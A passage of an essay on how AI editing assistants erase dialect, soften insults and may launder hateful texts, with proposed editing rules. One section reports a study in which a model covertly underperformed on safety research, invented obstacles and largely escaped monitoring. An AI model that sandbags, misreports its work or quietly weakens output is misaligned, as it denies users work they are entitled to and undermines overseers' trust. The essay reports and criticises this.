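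Training models to avoid offence does not explain the loss of dialect well. Avoiding offence doesn't require removing British spelling, yet the models that Kou and colleagues tested mostly matched it less after tuning. There is even less reason to change "Respected Sir" to "Hello". Navneet and colleagues found that politeness formulas were the markers models removed most often, but a model trained only to avoid offence should have kept them.

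Safety training might still affect dialect indirectly. Some safety classifiers wrongly label African American English (AAE) as hostile, and training a model to avoid text they flag would discourage AAE as well as abuse. This would matter less for Indian English, whose typical markers are courteous.

### Writing the whole text again

When an assistant edits a letter, it normally produces every word of the new version, including the ones it leaves alone, whereas a person editing by hand changes only what they mark. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, students revising their own essays typically changed the share of each type of word, such as nouns or pronouns, by less than 5%, far less than the models did in their rewrites.

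Regenerating a text gives a model many chances to change it, but doesn't explain why the changes tend to standardise and soften it. A model that merely copied carelessly would sometimes turn "please" into "kindly", as well as the reverse. A model can also regenerate a text without editing it heavily, since a strict instruction kept the edits light in Chen and Chen's tests.

In a small experiment with 200 texts, Navneet and colleagues marked the dialect features in each draft and constrained the model to copy them. The edits lost 47% fewer of these features, and similarity in meaning stayed within 2% of its earlier level. This shows that the way a model produces an edit affects how much dialect survives, but it does little to explain why the model would otherwise have replaced those words.

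### Why agreement between companies settles little

Van Nuenen found that assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google moved personal stories in the same direction. This is weak evidence for any single cause, because the companies' models have a lot in common. They learn from much of the same web text, go through similar preference and safety training, and write edits one token at a time. Some are also trained on other models' output. The instruction data for Olmo 3's Instruct version included text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so traits of one company's models can spread to another's.

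Differences between models are hard to interpret too. Navneet and colleagues conclude that "alignment strategy" matters more than a model's size, and suggest that Qwen3 kept more markers because its preference training probably covered more varieties of English. But they did not vary the alignment strategy, and their five models also differ in pretraining data and instruction tuning, and hardly differ in size. The choice of model explained only 3.7% of the variation in marker loss. Their explanation could be right, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the alternatives. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six tuned models and none of their base versions, so the preference it found could have arisen at any stage of training.

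### An experiment that would decide

The most useful experiment would compare one model's edits before and after safety training. Base models follow instructions poorly, so researchers would start from a version tuned to follow instructions but not trained on safety examples. They would train one copy on safety data and another on the same amount of harmless data, and would do this both with and without ordinary preference training.

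Each copy would edit four matched versions of the same letters, in Indian English and Standard American English, each with and without the insult. The instruction would stay the same, for example "Correct this letter". The researchers would also ask for some edits as a list of replacements instead of a new text. Speakers of Indian English would count the lost markers and the softened insults separately.

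The explanations predict different results:

- If safety training causes the softening, the copy with safety data will weaken "dirty villager" more often, but "kindly" will survive equally well in both.
- If ratings are responsible, ordinary preference training will increase the loss of markers even without any safety data.
- If the pretraining data are enough, the markers will already disappear from edits by the starting model.
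- If regeneration matters, asking for a list of replacements will reduce both kinds of loss.

The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times. When Kou and colleagues added the same large number of dialect examples to a model's preference data in four separate runs, the improvement in matching ranged from 0.023 to 0.090. With only one run per version, a difference of that size between versions could be due to chance.

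## Do writers want their dialect kept?

Many writers want to be able to use their dialect in casual messages but prefer the standard variety for formal emails. They also tend to want to decide for themselves. This evidence comes almost entirely from Black Americans. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of Indian, Nigerian, Singaporean or Scottish writers, or to have asked any large group whether an assistant should keep the dialect in a text it edits.

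### Email and text messages

In a study published in February 2025, 104 Black American adults who knew African American English (AAE) considered seven settings in which an AI system might use it. For each setting, they chose one of five answers. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

| Setting | Always standard English | Let the user switch | Detect and adapt | Always AAE | No preference |
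|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Avatar on a teaching platform | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Assistant for work | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Text message autocomplete | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

Three of the answers allow some AAE: always using it, letting the user switch, and detecting the user's variety. 75 people chose one of these for text messages, and 29 did for email. The same people answered both questions, so the gap reflects what they think suits each kind of writing, not how they feel about AAE in general.

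Automatic detection was popular for text messages (34 people) and very unpopular for email (3). This is likely because a wrong guess, such as a misplaced "finna", can do more harm in an email to an employer than in a text to a friend. More people chose letting the user switch than automatic detection in every setting except text messages, where the two tied.

Only the two autocomplete rows concern the user's own writing, and even there the system suggests words the user has not yet written. Someone who wants standard suggestions in email may already write standard English there, so their answer is weak evidence about whether they would want to keep a sentence in AAE that they put into a complaint on purpose. The sample was also fairly well educated (81 of the 104 had attended at least some college), so it may include more people who are used to switching between varieties.

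### Having one's own English corrected

Interviews show more directly how writers experience being edited. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black American users of writing tools. They then asked each participant to write gossip to a best friend in Google Docs, without worrying about spelling or grammar, and discussed the software's suggested corrections with them.

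Several people described the spellchecker's red underline as hurtful, especially when it marked their own name or another Black person's. One said she felt self-conscious using a word after the software had underlined it, even though she knew how to spell it. Another objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". Autocorrect annoyed people because they had to go back and undo it.

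Yet many of the same people valued the help. One hoped a text generator could get a job applicant's email past an automated HR filter. A portfolio manager complained that autocorrect "wasn't built for us", but she also described using Grammarly, a writing tool, to sound "a little bit more intelligent". She said it made the writer sound "like an American person, or like a Caucasian person". She did not equate sounding intelligent with sounding American or Caucasian, but she thought some readers did.

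A person can hold both views, wanting a tool that produces standard English on request and still resenting one that treats their own English as a mistake. A red line is also easier to tolerate than a rewrite, since the writer can see it and ignore it. How many people hold both views is unknown, because the researchers recruited the 13 participants partly through the lead researcher's social networks, and ten of them had at least a bachelor's degree.

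### Hearing one's dialect from a machine

People are much less keen on an assistant that speaks AAE to them. In the same interviews, ChatGPT continued each person's gossip in an imitation of their style. One woman called the attempt "almost disrespectful" and compared its slang to that of 1970s films. Others thought an assistant that could use AAE would be more inclusive.

In a larger experiment, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) found a mild preference for standard English among 498 AAE speakers. They answered hard questions about two short videos, with one agent suggesting answers in standard English for one video and another suggesting answers in AAE for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They relied slightly more on the standard English suggestions (d = 0.12), trusted that agent more (0.19) and found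 it more satisfying (0.20) and less frustrating (0.21). When asked directly which agent they preferred, they favoured the standard English one more clearly (0.44).

Some people commented that the AAE agent was more fun or more like themselves. Others said it sounded like a joke, or disliked AI using AAE "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". A separate group of 487 speakers of queer slang showed no significant preference between an agent using their slang and one using standard English. Findings about AAE may therefore not apply to Singlish or Scots.

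The quality of the imitation probably matters too. In the February 2025 research, 228 Black Americans rated continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For the interviews, they rated GPT's continuations 1.18 for containing features of AAE, and the speakers' actual words 0.18. They also thought GPT's versions sounded more like something a Black American would say (1.01 against 0.39). Heavy use of dialect did not in itself put them off. But for the tweets, they slightly agreed that Llama's continuations read like mockery (0.14), while they disagreed that the originals did (−0.79).

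None of this is a reason to remove AAE from a user's draft. A writer could object to an assistant that greets them in AAE and still expect it to leave "he be working" in their letter.

### The case for standardising

The best argument for standardising is that readers penalise writers for using dialect. *Language on Trial* describes harm to speakers of stigmatised dialects in criminal justice, employment, housing and education. Some of the consequences, such as losing a job or a flat, are much worse than sending a letter that sounds a little unlike its author. An outsider who urges the writer to keep their voice does not face these consequences.

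The first reader may also be a language model. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models matched texts in AAE and standard English, without stating the writers' race, and asked for judgments about the writers. The models gave the AAE writers less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had made models more positive when they discussed Black people openly, but it did not remove this prejudice against the dialect.

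Törnberg's 2026 tests, which found the large gap in judgments of professionalism described earlier, suggest that the problem still exists. If an employer uses a model with that bias to sort applications, an applicant who writes in AAE could lose out before anyone reads the application.

The penalty is also hard to see. A rejection letter does not mention grammar, so a writer may never learn that "discuss about" or "he be working" counted against them, and may never think to ask for standard English. This is the most serious argument for standardising without a request, because an assistant that standardises only when asked will fail the people who know least about how others judge their writing.

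Dialect can also cause honest misunderstandings. In AAE, a stressed "been" places an event in the distant past, so "I been did my homework" means the speaker finished it long ago. A reader who doesn't know the construction may mistake it for an error, and writing doesn't show the stress that would help a listener. That reader would understand the standard English version, "I finished my homework a long time ago."

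The case for standardising is strongest for a formal text sent to a stranger with power over the writer. It is weaker when the reader shares the writer's dialect. An Indian manager may find "Hello" from a junior employee abrupt where "Respected Sir" would have been normal. Standardising also protects the writer only partly, because a name or address can reveal much the same thing as the grammar.

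### Leaving the choice to the writer

The writer usually knows the reader better than the assistant does. They know whether a letter is going to a head office in Chicago or to an uncle who runs the firm, and whether they would rather risk a worse reception than sound like someone else. The survey supports letting writers decide whether to keep their dialect, since the same people gave different answers for different settings.

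An assistant isn't justified in changing a writer's dialect silently just because the writer doesn't know that a reader may hold it against them. It can tell the writer about that risk and offer a standard version, which gives them the same protection but lets them turn it down. After a silent change, they may send the letter to somebody who finds it oddly unlike them.

Keeping dialect may also matter to people other than the writer. If assistants turn every dialect into the standard variety, readers will see less of other varieties in formal writing and may grow even less tolerant of them. One of the 13 interviewees worried that children would come to think "this is the only way that you're supposed to speak". The worry is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to refuse a job applicant who asks for standard English, because applicants aren't responsible for changing employers' attitudes, especially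 when trying could lose them the job.

So the arguments on both sides mostly support letting the writer choose. They conflict only when the writer hasn't stated a preference and the assistant has to pick a default.

### When standard English changes the facts

Testimony raises a different problem, because a standardised statement can misstate what the witness said. The best evidence comes from court reporters, who produce the official record of what witnesses say. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how well court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe African American English (AAE).

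The 27 reporters who took part made up a third of the courts' official pool. They heard recordings of nine native speakers reading from a set of 83 sentences taken from real speech, such as "where my baby pacifier at?" Each sentence played twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

In an article for general readers about the study, Jones and Kalbfeld report that the court reporters transcribed 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the full sentences correctly. Certification requires 95% accuracy, but the tests mainly use the speech of lawyers and judges. In 31% of the sentences, the errors changed who did something, what happened, or when or where it happened. One reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood" and wrote "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and reverses the meaning. Black reporters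 did not do significantly better than white ones.

The 31% is not an estimate of how often an AI editor would make such mistakes, because many of the errors came from mishearing an accent, and an editor has the words on the page. But some reporters wrote down every word correctly and still explained the sentence wrongly when the researchers asked them to put it into "classroom English". That task is much closer to what an assistant does when it standardises a statement.

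Avoiding an offensive word can cause the same kind of damage. One test sentence meant "I got home a long time ago" and used a phrase containing the n-word that can mean "I" in AAE. One transcript left out the word and read "He got home", which changed the person and lost the time. An assistant that both softens slurs and standardises grammar could make this mistake in a witness statement, and the result would still read fluently.

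Jones and Kalbfeld describe an appeal involving the sentence "he finna shoot me", where "finna" means "about to". A judge said that nobody could tell the tense, because the sentence has no form of "to be". However, AAE lets speakers drop "is" but not "was", so the sentence can only mean that he is about to shoot. The tense mattered because the court had to decide whether the words were an excited utterance, which is something a person blurts out under the stress of an event. Courts may admit an excited utterance as evidence when they would exclude other second-hand statements. An editor who changed the sentence to "he was going to shoot me" would make a call for help during the event read like a report made afterward.

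A bad transcript can also harm the witness later. The idea for the study came from George Zimmerman's trial for killing the teenager Trayvon Martin, where a witness, Rachel Jeantel, had to defend herself against the claim that she had said something in an earlier deposition. Jones, who listened to the tape, and two other linguists concluded that she had not said it and the transcript was wrong. A witness whose statement an assistant has rewritten could face similar questions about sentences they never wrote.

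The study also gives some support to the other side. If trained court reporters misunderstand AAE, a police officer or an HR manager may too, and an accurate standard version would help them. The danger is in replacing the original, because a reader who sees only "He got home" can't tell that anything is missing, whereas an unfamiliar phrase at least prompts a question.

### Can writers put their voice back?

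If writers could easily restore their own style after an edit, unwanted standardising would matter less. The closest test used drafts written by AI rather than AI edits of people's own writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to produce texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology, and analysed the work of 81 participants. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they gave notes to OpenAI's o4-mini, then edited its draft to sound like themselves.

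The drafts often departed from the writer's wording immediately. In an example from Baumler and colleagues, someone wrote in their notes for a condolence letter that a friend's dog "wanted to greet everyone by licking them". In the draft, this became "excited licks and the happiest wiggle".

The researchers measured style with a program that gives similar scores to texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts towards the way each person wrote alone (g = 0.55, an effect size similar to Cohen's d) and away from AI writing (g = 0.41). It also moved them more towards the person's own style than towards other people's, so the editors did more than make the text sound generally human. But the finished texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the person's own (g = 1.43), and they were more alike than the texts people had written alone.

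The writers did not notice this gap. They rated their edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. The heavy AI users in the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues were satisfied, but they noticed that the essay sounded less like them. The difference may be that people feel more ownership of a draft they have put effort into changing.

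The program may also have measured things the writers didn't care about. Its scores correlated only weakly with their own ratings (r = 0.24). It compared each edited draft with just two samples of the person's writing, both from different tasks, so it may have underestimated how well they recovered their style. The writers may have tried less hard than they would in real life, since nobody was going to receive the vows or the apology.

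Unlike these participants, a writer who asks for an edit of their own text still has the original. They can compare the two versions and restore "dirty villager" if they notice it is missing. Baumler and colleagues did not test this, so their results cannot show how much of a writer's voice survives when the writer revises the AI's edit by hand.

Restoring a voice also takes work, and some writers have more to do than others. In *PersonaMail*, a study of eight people writing emails with AI, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2026) quote one participant who always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a greeting of their own and wished the tool would remember. Some participants in Baumler and colleagues' study changed American conventions to British ones or added religious language to a eulogy, and the researchers suggest that certain groups may need to edit more than others. The writer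 of the complaint letter would have to restore all five markers of Indian English, and do so again in the next letter, while someone who writes Standard American English would have no dialect to restore.

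## What rule should an assistant follow when the text may do harm?

An assistant should make the smallest edit that meets the request, correct errors while leaving dialect alone, and openly decline if the edit would help someone do harm. Deciding when an edit would do that is difficult because neither politeness nor insults reliably show whether a text is harmful.

### How an edit can launder a text

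Here is a second invented text, which the writer asks an assistant to "make sound respectable":

> Respected Residents, kindly do the needful about the family in Flat 12. We all know which community these dirty people are from. We discussed about it in the last meeting only. Nobody should talk to them or sell them anything untill they leave.

The notice and the complaint letter are both in Indian English, with "kindly", "do the needful", "discuss about" and a final "only" (as in "in the last meeting only", which means "just at the last meeting"). Each contains one misspelling and one insult. But the writer of the letter quotes an insult to report mistreatment, while the writer of the notice wants the neighbours to force a family out of its home because of its community.

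If the assistant only deletes "dirty", the second sentence becomes "We all know which community these people are from", and the writer is still calling for a boycott. Neighbours whom the insult would have put off may now agree with the rest of the message.

A full polish might produce "Residents are requested to limit contact with Flat 12 until alternative accommodation is found." This sounds like a decision by the housing committee. It no longer mentions the family's community, and the last few words make a forced departure sound like help with moving. Both edits make the notice seem more legitimate, but the polish does more damage because it also hides the motive. If the family took the original to the police, it would be good evidence that the neighbours were targeting them for their community, while the polished version would be much weaker evidence.

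An assistant can make a hateful text more presentable even without softening its language. It could keep "dirty", correct the grammar and clarify the call for a boycott, and the notice would be just as hateful but more effective.

### Does rewording make a claim more believable?

Laundering is a bigger danger if wording affects how readers judge a text's claims. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI models as the readers in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* They paired each claim, taken from a scientific paper, with the original table or figure that supports it and an altered version that refutes it. A separate model reworded the claims. Eleven open models then judged each claim against each version of the evidence ten times, and the researchers used the share of "support" answers to measure confidence.

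The table shows how much that share changed after rewording, from the lowest to the highest of the 11 models. A change of +0.05 means five more "support" answers in every 100.

| Change to the claim | When the evidence supports it | When the evidence refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | −0.011 to +0.014 | −0.013 to +0.026 |
| Make it more convincing to reviewers | −0.065 to −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.010 |
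| Make the tone more cautious | +0.018 to +0.062 | +0.024 to +0.090 |
| Insert one cautious word, such as "approximately" | +0.004 to +0.025 | +0.014 to +0.037 |

A cautious tone made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence contradicted, and even one cautious word had a small effect. Asking for more convincing wording tended to backfire, since six models became significantly less confident in claims that the evidence supported. Correcting the grammar had the least effect. Its effect on refuted claims was statistically significant in six models but always small.

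The models' final verdicts mostly stayed the same because their initial confidence was usually almost total, so a shift of a few hundredths rarely changed the outcome. Wu and colleagues suggest that style could matter more in difficult or subjective cases, where a judge starts out undecided.

Some of the shift is also reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is easier to support than "30%". The effect remained after the researchers removed rewrites that put such hedges before numbers or comparisons. However, four researchers checked 282 rewrites and judged that about 18% had changed the meaning, so the experiment did not fully separate style from content. That distinction matters less for laundering. "Some residents feel the family may not be a good fit" is harder to dispute than "these dirty people" because it is a weaker claim.

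Wu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments in which rewording a scientific paper raised the scores that AI reviewers gave it. The researchers in those experiments were trying to raise the scores, which may explain the stronger effect. All of this evidence concerns AI judges and scientific writing, and nobody seems to have tested whether people are more willing to act on a hostile notice after an assistant has polished it. The evidence gives some reason to worry more about changes of tone than about corrected grammar, but it does not show how large the danger is.

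### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The rules below come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries do not mention the editing rules, but both updates also included small changes that the notes don't describe.

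When a user asks the model to translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text, OpenAI tells it not to change "any aspects of the text" that the user didn't ask it to change. The model may point out other problems separately. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for type labels in code that contains a bug. The model should add the labels, leave the bug in place and mention it below the code. An assistant that followed this rule would not replace "dirty villager" when asked to correct the complaint letter. The rule is less helpful with "discuss about", because the model still has to decide whether the phrase is an error.

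OpenAI also allows models to transform text that they may not write themselves, for example by translating it, summarising it or improving its grammar. The result must use only the user's own material and add nothing new that OpenAI disallows. OpenAI reasons that the extra risk is small because the user already has the text and could correct the spelling with many other tools. This matters for testimony because it lets a model reproduce a slur in a victim's statement.

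Under OpenAI's rules, a model should probably refuse to edit the notice. The rules require models to refuse to improve a user's plan for illegal conduct, and organising neighbours to drive out a family because of its community is illegal in many places. The same permission to transform "sensitive" content, which includes hateful content, would on a narrow reading let a model correct the notice's grammar, but it doesn't override OpenAI's other rules. Making the notice "sound respectable" would also require new wording, which goes beyond a limited transformation. The rules are less clear about a text that insults a community without calling for any action, which may be legal.

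OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors could affect survivors of abuse, because it applies even to text the user supplies. Models are allowed to handle non-graphic references to abuse in a person's account of what happened to them, but an assistant might not reproduce part of a survivor's police statement that describes childhood abuse in explicit detail. The assistant should then identify the passage it left out, so that the survivor can restore the original wording.

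OpenAI's rules also include an example of declining in part. A user asks for an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active", with "no white people". The model should write the advertisement without the racial exclusion and tell the user why it is missing. If the user excludes parents instead, the model should include that. This solution is imperfect, since the user can still quietly turn white applicants away and the advertisement will look fair. But the partial refusal makes sense because the user still needs a roommate, which gives the advertisement a legitimate purpose without the exclusion. The notice has no such purpose, because removing the attempt to drive out the family leaves nothing to edit.

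Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, how much its help adds to what people can already get, and whether the conversation shows harmful intent. They also suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Most people who send a complaint that quotes an insult just want to complain, but it is hard to think of a good reason for wanting the notice to sound respectable. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits using Claude to promote hatred or discrimination.

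Both companies expect openness from their models. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to decline without giving its reasons, but they regard secretly providing a weakened result as dishonest. OpenAI tells models not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and to mention anything they have done that might surprise a reasonable user. Removing an insult from a complaint surely qualifies. These documents describe what the companies intend, and checking whether the models comply requires tests such as the one Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

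### Four possible defaults

Writers often give no instructions about dialect or tone, so an assistant needs a default. The table shows how an assistant would handle the two invented texts under each of four defaults if it did not consider harm.

| Default | Complaint letter, "correct this" | Notice, "make this sound respectable" |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise | Removes all five dialect markers | Makes the notice look official |
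| Mirror the writer | Keeps the dialect and the anger | Improves the notice in the neighbours' own English |
| Ask first | Asks which English to use and how much to change | Asks the same questions, then does the edit |
| Make the smallest edit | Corrects "infront" | Corrects "untill" and removes "dirty" |

Standardising best protects a writer who doesn't know that their reader is prejudiced. It is also the easiest default to specify, because dictionaries and style guides describe Standard American English in detail, while even strong models often misidentify other varieties. But it imposes one solution on writers whose preferences depend on the occasion, and it can change the facts in testimony.

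Mirroring the writer works best when the assistant has to write new sentences. A novelist who asks for a smoother paragraph in Singlish wants the new wording in Singlish too. But models that imitate a dialect tend to exaggerate it.

A good human editor asks first, and asking makes the most sense when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, as with a statement for a court. It is slow for everyday requests, and somebody who types "fix this" on a phone probably doesn't want to answer questions about varieties of English. Asking also does little to prevent harm, because the writer of the notice can answer every question honestly and still get the edit.

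If an assistant makes the smallest edit by default, its mistakes will be small too. A writer can check one changed word at a glance and ask for more changes if they want them, but may never notice what a complete rewrite left out. With this default, however, the assistant may change too little. A person who asks for a professional letter and gets back one corrected spelling has reason to be annoyed.

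The assistant should therefore make the smallest edit that meets the request, match any new sentences to the writer's variety and register, standardise when the writer wants that, and ask a question only when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. These four defaults don't prevent laundering, because they would all help the writer of the notice, so the assistant also needs to check for harm separately.

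### A rule in five steps

A workable rule could go like this:

1. Identify the level of editing the writer asked for. If the request is vague, choose the lighter level and offer to do more.
2. Correct errors and leave dialect alone, unless the writer asks for a different variety.
3. Judge harm by what the person wants to achieve, who could get hurt and what the edit would add.
4. Check that the verdict would be the same if the text were in standard English.
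5. Edit the text, edit it with a visible note, or openly decline.

For the first two steps, the assistant needs to treat "correct this" as a request to fix only what counts as an error in the writer's own dialect. If it can't tell whether a missing "the" is a mistake or a feature of the dialect, it can leave the phrase alone and mention it to the writer.

The check for harm covers the purpose of the request as well as the text. If the family in Flat 12 finds the notice on a stairwell and asks an assistant to translate it for the police, the text is the same, but the family needs an exact translation that keeps "dirty". The table shows how the check applies to this case and several others.

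| Text and request | Purpose | Who could get hurt | What the edit adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint letter, "correct this" | To get a hearing | The manager, if the complaint is false | One correct spelling | Edit |
| Novel with a bigoted character, "improve the dialogue" | Fiction | Nobody directly | More convincing dialogue | Edit |
| Leaflet calling a government criminal, "make this clearer" | Political persuasion | Politicians' reputations | Clarity | Edit, with a note about any doubtful fact |
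| Notice, "translate this for the police" | To report a threat | Nobody | An exact translation | Edit without softening |
| Notice, "make this sound respectable" | To drive out a family | The family | Credibility | Decline |

A complaint can hurt an innocent manager, but an investigator's job is to find out whether it is true, and softening the letter would make that harder. The leaflet will offend the government's supporters, but an assistant that edits only moderate opinions would be taking sides. OpenAI tells its models to generally fulfil requests to argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion.

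Correcting a spelling adds very little to the text, while a more cautious or official tone can make a hostile claim easier to accept. New arguments would add even more. Sometimes the user's request makes it easy to judge how much an edit adds, as when the writer of the notice asks for it to sound respectable.

Before declining to edit a text, the assistant should consider the same content in standard English. This guards against the prejudice that Törnberg found in models' judgments of African American English (AAE). If the assistant would edit the standard English version, the writer's dialect has probably influenced its decision. The comparison can also reveal harm that the original wording obscures. "Respected Residents" and "kindly" could make the notice seem courteous, but without them it is plainly a call for a boycott.

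This check can fail because a model that misreads AAE may also translate it badly in its own reasoning, and then both verdicts will be wrong in the same way. Developers would need to test the check on matched texts that speakers of the dialect have approved. It is still worth including, because a model that never makes the comparison cannot catch the mistake.

### The rule applied to the letter and the notice

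If the writer of the complaint says "correct this letter", the assistant changes "infront" to "in front" and returns the rest unchanged. It doesn't need to ask questions or add a warning about offensive language. "I will not forget it" means the same in standard English, so the dialect gives no reason to treat it as a threat.

If the writer says "make this professional", the assistant can change more of the text. Professional Indian English allows "Respected Sir" and "kindly", so those stay. The assistant might break the letter into paragraphs and replace the vague "my matter" with "my complaint against the floor manager". It should keep "dirty villager", HR's reply and the detail about the bathroom. It could then add a short note: "I kept the manager's exact words because they are your evidence. Adding the date and the names of witnesses would help. I can also do a version in American English."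 The assistant must not invent the date or the witnesses.

The assistant should refuse to help with the notice. It could reply, "I won't help with this notice, because it asks people to force a family out over their community." It might offer to help with a genuine dispute, such as noise at night. But if the writer answers "fine, say they are noisy", the assistant has reason to think the complaint is a pretext for the same campaign, and it should not write it. It can help if the writer describes something specific that the family did, as long as the new text is about that conduct and doesn't call for a boycott.

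The rule will miss some harmful texts, because writers can hide their purpose. An assistant that edits a harmful notice that looks innocent has made a mistake that a careful human editor could also make. Treating every complaint about a neighbour as suspicious would catch a few more of these notices but fail many people with ordinary complaints.

### Why the assistant should decline openly

Some readers may feel that the writer of the notice deserves a bad edit. The assistant could drop the insult, soften the call for a boycott and return a feeble notice without explaining the changes. This would probably frustrate the writer, and it would avoid an argument.

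Models may already do something similar in other work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research to make models more capable. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance, and the company wrote that for many such tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right.

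That result comes from coding, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The result shows that a capable model can do poor work without saying so, though not that assistants sabotage edits. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will either help properly or refuse.

The habit would be worse in an editor because a model's ethical doubts will sometimes be mistaken. A model might mistake a survivor's account of a shooting for a glorification of violence, as the small models did in the interviews with gun violence survivors. The survivor can dispute an open refusal, but may give the police a statement without knowing that the model weakened it. Ferrara and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often softened offensive sentences and rarely refused, so silent changes are the more common risk.

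A visible note serves the same purpose when the assistant edits a text but leaves something out. OpenAI already requires a model to tell the user what type of information is missing, and why, when local law forces it to omit content. An assistant that removes a slur on its own initiative should tell the user at least as much.

An assistant working inside another program may have nowhere to show a note, for example when an editing button replaces a paragraph in place. If the program will use the output directly, OpenAI tells the model to return the transformed text without comment. In that case the assistant should make only the changes the user asked for and leave doubtful words alone. If it has to refuse, OpenAI wants it to use the format's own way of refusing, or break the format and refuse in plain text.

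### Reclaimed slurs from an unknown writer

An assistant usually can't tell whether a person who writes "queer", or a much harsher word, belongs to the group it insults. Models are also bad at distinguishing reclaimed slurs from abuse. Both problems seem to undermine a rule that depends on judgment.

Under this rule, the assistant has to decide only whether its edit would help to hurt somebody, which is a smaller task than a moderator's job of deciding whether a word is acceptable in general. A gay man's joking greeting to a friend and a novelist's dialogue have no harmful aim, whoever wrote them. If the purpose is unclear and the request is to correct the spelling, leaving the slur in place gives the writer nothing new, while removing it could erase an expression of identity, a joke or a piece of evidence.

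The assistant shouldn't ask writers to state their race or sexuality. Someone with bad intentions could lie, and an honest writer might find the question insulting. OpenAI also tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A question about the edit itself, such as "Will readers outside your circle see this?", helps the assistant give useful advice without making writers prove they're entitled to use the word.

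The assistant will still make mistakes. A message that says "hey" followed by a slur could be a greeting or the start of a harassment campaign, and the assistant may see only that one line. With so little context, the smallest edit is a reasonable compromise, but a request to make the message more hurtful would show that it is meant to hurt.

### Is a spelling fix worth refusing?

Suppose the writer of the notice asks only for spelling corrections. Changing "untill" to "until" gives almost no help, since any spellchecker can do it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, correcting grammar also had little effect on whether models believed a claim. OpenAI's reason for allowing transformations applies strongly here, and so does Anthropic's instruction to consider how much Claude's help adds.

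Refusing to edit the notice still seems right, though only narrowly. The writer loses nothing legitimate, since the only use for the corrected notice is to drive out the family. A writer could also ask for the spelling first, then the grammar, then a calmer tone and a better heading. No single edit would add much, but together they would produce the polished notice that the assistant would have refused to write at the start. If the assistant judges the purpose at the first request, it doesn't have to decide later which edit goes too far.

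An assistant can edit hateful text when no plan to hurt anyone is involved. For example, someone might want the spelling corrected in a furious diary entry about an ex-husband's family. The entry may be unfair, but correcting it puts nobody in danger, and refusing would amount to punishing the writer for being angry. The assistant can fix the spelling without softening the anger. If the writer then asks for help turning the entry into a post that names the family and urges people to harass them, the assistant should decline because the purpose is now to cause harm.

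### How many questions are too many?

An assistant following a five-step rule could easily irritate writers by asking about the reader, the variety, the tone and the slur before making even a small correction. A distressed writer may find so many questions especially hard, and could feel cross-examined.

Most of the steps don't need an answer from the writer, however. The assistant can read the request, edit lightly and state any assumption that matters. OpenAI recommends the same approach to uncertainty in general. In its example, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model answers for the city in New York and mentions that there are other Rochesters. For the complaint letter, the assistant can finish the edit and add "I kept this in Indian English", so that a writer who wanted American English can easily ask for it.

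Asking before editing makes sense when the assistant can't produce a useful draft without the answer, or when the writer may act on a wrong guess. For example, a witness statement might contain "I been told him." With the stressed "been" of African American English, this means that the speaker told him long ago, but a reader could take it to mean that somebody told the speaker something about him. If the witness wants a standard English version, the assistant should ask which meaning is right, since the spelling doesn't show it and a mistake could change the evidence.

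An assistant could ask even fewer questions if it remembered a writer's preferences, but a single setting wouldn't suit every kind of text. Many of the Black Americans surveyed wanted standard English in email and some room for AAE in text messages. An assistant could remember a preference for each kind of text and mention it when it applies, so that a writer who chose American English for a job application doesn't later find it in a letter to an uncle.

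## How can faithful editing be measured?

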